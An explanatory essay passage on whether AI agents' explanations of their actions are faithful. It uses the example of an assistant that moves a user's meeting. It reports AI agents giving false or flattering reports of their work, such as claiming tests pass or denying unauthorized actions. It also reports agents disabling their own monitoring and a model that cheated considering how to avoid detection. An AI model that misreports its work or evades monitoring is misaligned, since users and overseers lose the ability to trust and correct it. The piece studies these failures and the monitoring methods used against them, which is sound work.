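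The testers need many runs because a model can act differently on identical inputs. They also need to remove inputs both one at a time and together. If either message alone would have been enough to produce 18 moves, removing one would have changed nothing, and the testers might have concluded that neither mattered. Even a careful test shows only what the assistant tends to do with such inputs, so some doubt remains about the decision it made at noon. Choosing what to remove is harder than it was for the messaging agent, whose SHAP-based reasons drew on a fixed list of 58 features.

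Research on language models mostly uses a simpler version of this test, with multiple-choice questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets it out formally. A model receives a question *x*, writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") and answers. It then receives the same question with a hint *h* that points to a particular answer. Researchers consider only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently made a difference there:

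measured faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 80 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of them, measured faithfulness is 25%.

### What the hint tests found

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models in several ways, for instance by showing them worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models shifted towards the biased answers and justified them on other grounds. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the bias. Newer "reasoning" models, which write at length before they answer, did better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of these models hints to the answer and found that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

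More recent results suggest that a model's reasoning and its final answer can differ sharply. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to a range of open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged it in 97.8% of traces and 5.3% of answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Ruth normally receives the equivalent of the answer. Her assistant might write in its reasoning that Omar prefers Friday and then send her a message that mentions only the flight.

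A user may not be able to see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI says it hides its models' chain of thought from users, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. The audit panel in SpotMe did show users a model's reasons for staying silent, but the model had written those too, so users couldn't tell whether they matched its actual reasoning.

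Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the method of measurement. *Lie to Me* reports overall faithfulness of 69.7% using one automatic method of classifying the reasoning and 82.6% using another. A difference of a few points between two models in separate studies is therefore little evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a more basic objection. Reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and it can mention the hint without having relied on it, for example when the hint comes up only in a final check of an answer the model had already reached. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might influence the answer without being mentioned. It could lead the model to accept an argument it would otherwise reject, or slightly bias many steps, so that no single sentence shows its influence. The paper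 restarts the reasoning from different points to see where the final answer begins to shift.

The objection is fair as a point about the models, since leaving out a reason is different from making one up, but it helps Ruth less. "You're both free on Friday" may describe a real step in the assistant's reasoning. But if she would have objected to Omar's preference deciding the matter, she needed to know about that preference, and the explanation omitted it.

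### Agents' reports of what they did

An agent's report of what it did is easier to check than its stated reason for doing it, because the report can be compared with a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared the two for 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The typical session had 59 actions and ended with a report containing four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a second model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

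A report isn't bad just because it is short, and Ruth couldn't treat a short one as a sign of problems with the agent's code. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed that code as in other sessions, with a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

The wrong claims the researchers found by hand are more worrying than the missing ones. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but had only inspected existing work. The researchers suggest that an agent may well have "believed" it had reached the state it described. For Ruth, the equivalent would be "Omar is fine with Friday" when the log contains an invitation to Omar but no reply.

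When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further its work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). Suppose Ruth's assistant plans to ask Omar about Friday and then move the meeting, but skips the question because his calendar is free. Its report could easily say that it asked him.

Another AI can check the report against the log, but it may accept claims that the log doesn't support. In the same research, a person checked 99 claims against the logs and found 63 unsupported. The AI model that judged the same claims accepted 37 of those 63. A stronger model might do better, but its developers would have to test it against human checkers first.

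Agents can also give false reports after exceeding their authority, when accurate reports matter most. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that 5% to 71% of agents' reports after knowingly unauthorized actions were false, depending on the model. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

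All this evidence comes from tasks that people assigned. It includes choices that agents made unasked within those tasks, but it can't show whether agents report less accurately on work they start themselves. People are less likely, though, to catch a false report about work they didn't ask for. A developer who asked for working code will sooner or later run it, whereas Ruth may never ask Omar whether he really agreed to Friday.

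A product can reduce her dependence on the model by having ordinary software write the factual part of each message. The line "Omar: Thursday 3:00 to Friday 10:00, room released" can come directly from the log, with a link to the airline's email from the input record. The model's reason can follow under a label such as "The assistant's explanation". The log can also support the claim that the model changed nothing else, which the model shouldn't make by itself.

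### Turning internal activity into text

Developers can also get evidence by measuring a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes how Anthropic translates activations into English.

The method uses two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. The researchers score the result as

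variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test whether a description was connected to the model's behaviour, the researchers used a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, Claude usually stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Such interventions succeeded only about half the time. The researchers were applying the logic of the faithfulness test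 inside the model, by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the output changed.

Text readings can reveal things that a model doesn't write. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports one case in which the readings indicated that a model that had cheated on a training task was considering how to avoid detection.

But the readings can be false too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require the text to describe the model's thoughts accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readings were often right about the theme and wrong about the details. For example, a reading of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. A reading from Ruth's assistant might therefore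 be good evidence that, at noon, the model was representing a travel delay, but poor evidence of which flight was involved. Even a correct reading shows only that the model represented the delay, not that the delay was why it acted.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely towards safety work with nearer benefits. The team was finding it feasible to translate model activity into text, and Anthropic had built monitors with this method that already run in production. The team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

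Lindsey also argued that this is urgent because more of a model's work may be happening without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, comparing a model's message with its written reasoning will catch fewer unfaithful explanations.

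For now, text readings are more useful to a developer investigating a complaint than to Ruth, who can't measure her assistant's activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general because many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also try to make models report honestly. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Both documents describe intended behaviour and cover unrequested action, honesty about actions and checking in with people.

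Claude's constitution holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, who stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do. If Claude declines a task, it may suggest an alternative but should not carry it out unless asked. OpenAI more explicitly allows agents to make choices they weren't asked to make. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October update goes further, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

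Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This matters particularly for proactive agents because, without a request, they have little other evidence of what people want.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to be honest about their actions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, including its mistakes, and should report any rogue behaviour of its own without being asked. Its reasoning should also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the true reasons for its behaviour. OpenAI's updated Model Spec requires models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. The 2025 edition stated explicitly that a model that had taken a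 consequential or unauthorized action, even by accident, should tell the user and give its reasons. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two editions line by line, considers them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so during long tasks Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. The 2025 Model Spec asks models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Under either document, Ruth's assistant should hesitate longer over the invitation to Omar than over the entry in her own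 calendar.

Neither document can guarantee a faithful explanation, even from a model that follows it perfectly. A model can obey a rule against lying by reporting only what it has evidence for. To give the true cause of its action, it also needs access to that cause, and the hint tests suggest that it often lacks this access or doesn't use it. Developers can therefore reasonably expect an honest model to be right when it says "I moved the meeting at noon", but the same model may be wrong when it says "I moved it because of your flight".

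Evidence that models comply with their written principles is patchy. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Incidents such as the false police tip show that training on written principles doesn't prevent every violation. They don't show how common violations are, because they came to light only when someone compared what an agent had done with what it was supposed to do.
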